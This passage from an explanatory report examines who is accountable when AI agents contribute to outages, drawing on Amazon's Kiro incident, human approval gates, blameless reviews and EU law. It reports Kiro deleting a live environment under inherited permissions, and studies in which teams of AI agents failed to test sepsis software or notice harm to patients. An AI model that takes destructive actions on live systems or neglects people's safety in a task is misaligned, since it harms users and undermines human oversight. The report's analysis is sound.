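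In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It did not say how long the disruption lasted or whether Kiro had deleted anything.

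The two accounts mostly emphasise different parts of the same event. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives more of the newspaper's findings, along with Amazon's reply that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Each part suggests that someone different could have prevented the outage.

| Part of the account | Source | Who could have prevented the outage |
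|---|---|---|
| Kiro chose to delete the environment | Financial Times | Kiro's developers, by blocking deletions or requiring separate confirmation |
| Kiro asks for authorisation by default | Amazon | The engineers, by keeping that setting and reading the requests |
| The engineer's role allowed too much | Amazon | Whoever set up and reviewed the role |
| Kiro had the same permissions as its operator | Financial Times | Whoever decided that agents should inherit a person's access |
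| Nobody else had to approve the change | Financial Times | The managers who set the rules for changing live systems |

"User error" suggests a mistake by the engineer using the tool, but someone else may have misconfigured the role long before. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have deleted the environment. However, the excessive permissions did no harm until something used them, and an engineer might have chosen a smaller repair. To find out whether the AI made the outage more likely, someone would have to compare how often engineers and agents delete an environment when given the same problem. Amazon, which sells Kiro and so has an interest in the answer, told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

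Amazon confirms that it then introduced mandatory peer review for access to live (production) systems. This would catch mistakes by people as well as by Kiro, so it is consistent with Amazon's explanation. But it is a change to company rules, which suggests that the company was better placed than the engineer to prevent the outage. Amazon also does not make clear whether a colleague reviews each change or only the decision to grant access. If colleagues review only the decision to grant access, an agent could still delete an environment once it had access.

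#### Advice from an outdated wiki

After several outages of its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon said that one had involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

The engineer could have checked the advice, but the wiki's owners could also have updated the page, and the tool's developers could have shown how old the page was. Amazon makes a good point about its systems, because limiting how far a mistake spreads works whether the mistake comes from a wiki, a tool or a person.

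Accounts conflict over what approval rules Amazon introduced after these outages. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. That could mean an approval rule or something milder. The only new approval rule Amazon has confirmed is the peer review that followed the December disruption.

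### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

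An on-call engineer who approves an agent's repair at 3 a.m. is in a similar position. If the engineer reads in the request that the dry run passed, they have little reason to suspect that it tested the wrong records. Afterwards, someone who never saw the request may take the approval as proof of carelessness.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that people can't reliably do the checking the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies can then do harm, because officials may adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, and later blame that person for missing them. Green wants agencies to show that both the algorithm and the proposed oversight work before using either.

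Some evidence on approval gates supports Green, since people blocked few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. But in Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who had not seen the agent's verdict caught most of the attacks it had called harmless. A named person who has the time, information and power to refuse can therefore add real control. Green objects to assuming, without testing, that this happens.

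Operations teams can test their human oversight more easily than a court or a benefits office can, because they often learn within hours whether a repair worked. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. It recommends recording the named reviewer, what they may decide, when they should step in, whom to call, and what happened when the system malfunctioned.

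| Condition | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | One person approved the action and knew it was their job | A shared account approved it |
| Time | Approvers open the data before they decide | Most approvals take a few seconds |
| Information | The request shows the expected effect, the evidence and how to undo the action | The request shows only a command |
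| Skill | Approvers reject most planted bad requests | They approve them |
| Power to refuse | Refusals stop the action, and nobody suffers for a reasonable one | The agent tries another route, or managers press for approval |

The skill test needs enough cases to estimate the approvers' rejection rate precisely. If they reject 18 of 20 planted requests, their true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If any of the conditions fails, the people who designed the gate should answer for the actions that get through, because the approver had no fair chance to stop them.

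### Blameless review of shared decisions

Blameless postmortems are meant to keep engineers from taking the blame for a system's failures. The reason is practical, since engineers who expect punishment will hide what they did, and the team will not learn why a sensible person made the mistake. This applies equally when the engineer was following an agent's advice. It doesn't apply to the agent, which can't be fired, so reviewers can criticise its work harshly.

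Concluding that "the AI got it wrong" can end a review too early, just as concluding "user error" can. In the wiki incident, either conclusion would leave the outdated page in place for the next engineer. In its statement on the December disruption, Amazon describes an internal process for reviewing incidents even if no customer noticed them. A blameless review of that disruption would start from the user error and ask why the role had such broad permissions, although the statement, as a public rebuttal, has a different purpose.

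Safety researchers sometimes use a *substitution test*, in which they consider whether a colleague with the same training and information would have acted the same way. Reviewers can apply this test to approvals because an audit trail contains the request as it appeared on screen. They could mix the request Omar approved with several others and show them to five colleagues who don't know what happened. If four approve it, the request is misleading and the team should change it. If all five refuse, Omar may have been tired, rushed or poorly trained, and the team can investigate each possibility.

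Even in a blameless review, each repair needs an owner who is accountable for finishing it. Blameless review also assumes good intentions, which is harder to defend if someone knowingly switches off an approval prompt. But the problem is the prompt itself if half the team has switched it off because it appears hundreds of times a day.

### How responsibility thins out

Many teams contribute to an agent's action. In the payment incident, one team may have installed the agent, another may have set its permissions, and a third may have written the rollback runbook, while an outside company trained the model. Each could reasonably assume that someone else had checked whether the old release could read new payments.

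People feel less responsible for acting when others could act too, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students talking over an intercom heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each had a 31% chance of acting independently, the chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, about the same as for one person alone. A company that adds four reviewers to a change may get no more checking than it had with one.

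#### Teams of AI agents

AI agents in a team can do worse than one agent alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. Each team had eight coders and a project manager that divided up the work. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic.

In one task, the agents used the records of 400 intensive care patients to build software that decides whom to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested the software on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. It had to catch at least 95% of the cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict, because treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The budget covers treatment for only 14 of the 100 patients, so software that kept to it would miss at least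 half of the sepsis cases.

The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 for the two weaker models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. An operations team therefore can't predict how a group of agents will behave from a single agent's results or from the group's results on another task.

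Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out why. The Mythos Preview teams were less likely to have any agent test the finished software on real data, notice harm to patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task across the models. The link was weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

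The researchers tried several remedies on the sepsis task:

- Reviewing one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.
- Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager.
- A group chat partly helped the two most capable models.
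- Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked well for three of the five models.
- Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager was the only remedy that worked reliably for all five.

The specification alone helped modestly and did not make agents test more often. It seems to have made each coder more cautious, while the safety lead made it more likely that someone examined the whole system.

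The study treats the single agent's choice as the right one. This is reasonable when a missed case is fatal, but a team that favoured the budget was still following one of its instructions. The agents were all Claude models, and they were building software rather than responding to an outage.

With those limits, the results support naming one incident commander. A shared chat channel where everyone is responsible resembles the arrangements that failed. The comparison also suggests that a commander should do more than wait for reports. The coders who had to report concerns could report only what they noticed, and many may never have run the complete system. In the payment incident, every team could report that its own service was healthy while customers still couldn't pay. Sabrina, the commander in Google's example, could prevent this by assigning one person to place test orders throughout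 the incident.

### What EU law requires

European law places most duties on organisations rather than on the person who clicks "approve". The AI Act distinguishes *providers*, which develop AI systems, from *deployers*, which use them in their work. Its strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which probably don't include most incident assistants.

#### Which incident tools are high-risk

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises the most relevant category as AI intended to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component in July. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems intended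 only for user assistance, service efficiency or automation do not have a safety purpose. The Act's original preamble also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

The classifications below are a reading of these texts, not official examples.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic assistant at the online shop | No | The shop is not critical infrastructure |
| Assistant that sorts security alerts at an electricity company | Probably not | Its purpose is solely cybersecurity |
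| Agent that restarts services at a cloud provider | Unclear | It depends on whether a failure would endanger people or property |
| Agent that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Yes | It protects people and property |
| Tool that rates on-call engineers using incident records | Probably | Evaluating workers is a separate high-risk use |

A provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding an approval gate. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and human involvement helps only to show that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. Linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a provider couldn't avoid the rules by splitting diagnosis, approval and repair among three agents. These guidelines are a draft and will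 not bind the courts.

#### Duties and dates

For high-risk systems, Article 12 requires automatic logging, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people who have support and "the necessary competence, training and authority". Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, report serious incidents and tell workers before using such a system at the workplace.

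These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that have their own EU safety laws. A system on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. Organisations must already take measures to improve their staff's understanding of the AI they use, including ordinary assistants, but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

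#### Reporting an incident

Two other laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, whether or not AI played a part. The NIS2 Directive covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, cloud computing and online marketplaces. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, payment firms and other financial companies.

| | NIS2, significant incidents | DORA, major incidents |
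|---|---|---|
| First notice | 24 hours after becoming aware | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller report | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after the first notice |
| Final report | One month after the fuller report | One month after the latest interim report |

If a payment firm classified an outage as major at 16:00, it would have to notify its regulator by 20:00, perhaps before anyone had confirmed the cause. An AI agent could help collect the facts, but the firm should label any untested diagnosis as untested in its report.

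Agents also make it harder to tell when the reporting period starts. If an agent finds signs of a break-in at 02:00 and nobody reads its note until 09:00, the company could argue that it became aware at 09:00. Neither law specifies whether an agent's finding counts as awareness. Counting from 02:00 avoids the argument and gives the team a good reason to have the agent wake someone.

Both laws also make senior managers answerable. NIS2 requires them to approve and oversee security measures, and countries must make it possible to hold them liable for breaches. Under DORA, a financial firm's management is ultimately responsible for technology risk, and the firm remains fully responsible for its legal duties when it buys a service from an outside provider.

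A company that loses money because of a supplier's faulty agent will usually have to rely on its contract. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost private data, so it would not cover the company's lost sales.

#### What a team must be able to show

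A team that uses an AI assistant should be able to show what the assistant was for, who supervised it, how those people were trained, and what they had the power to stop. For each incident, the team should also be able to show when the assistant first found evidence, when a person learned of it, and who decided whether to notify a regulator. Only some teams are legally required to produce all of this, but any team would need it to explain a bad outcome fairly.

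Some of this evidence may belong to the supplier. Article 26 requires a deployer to keep only the logs under its control, and if the assistant runs on a supplier's servers, the deployer may have little more than the assistant's final messages. The deployer could then meet the logging rule and still be unable to explain what happened, so its contract with the supplier should guarantee access to the full record, including after the contract ends.
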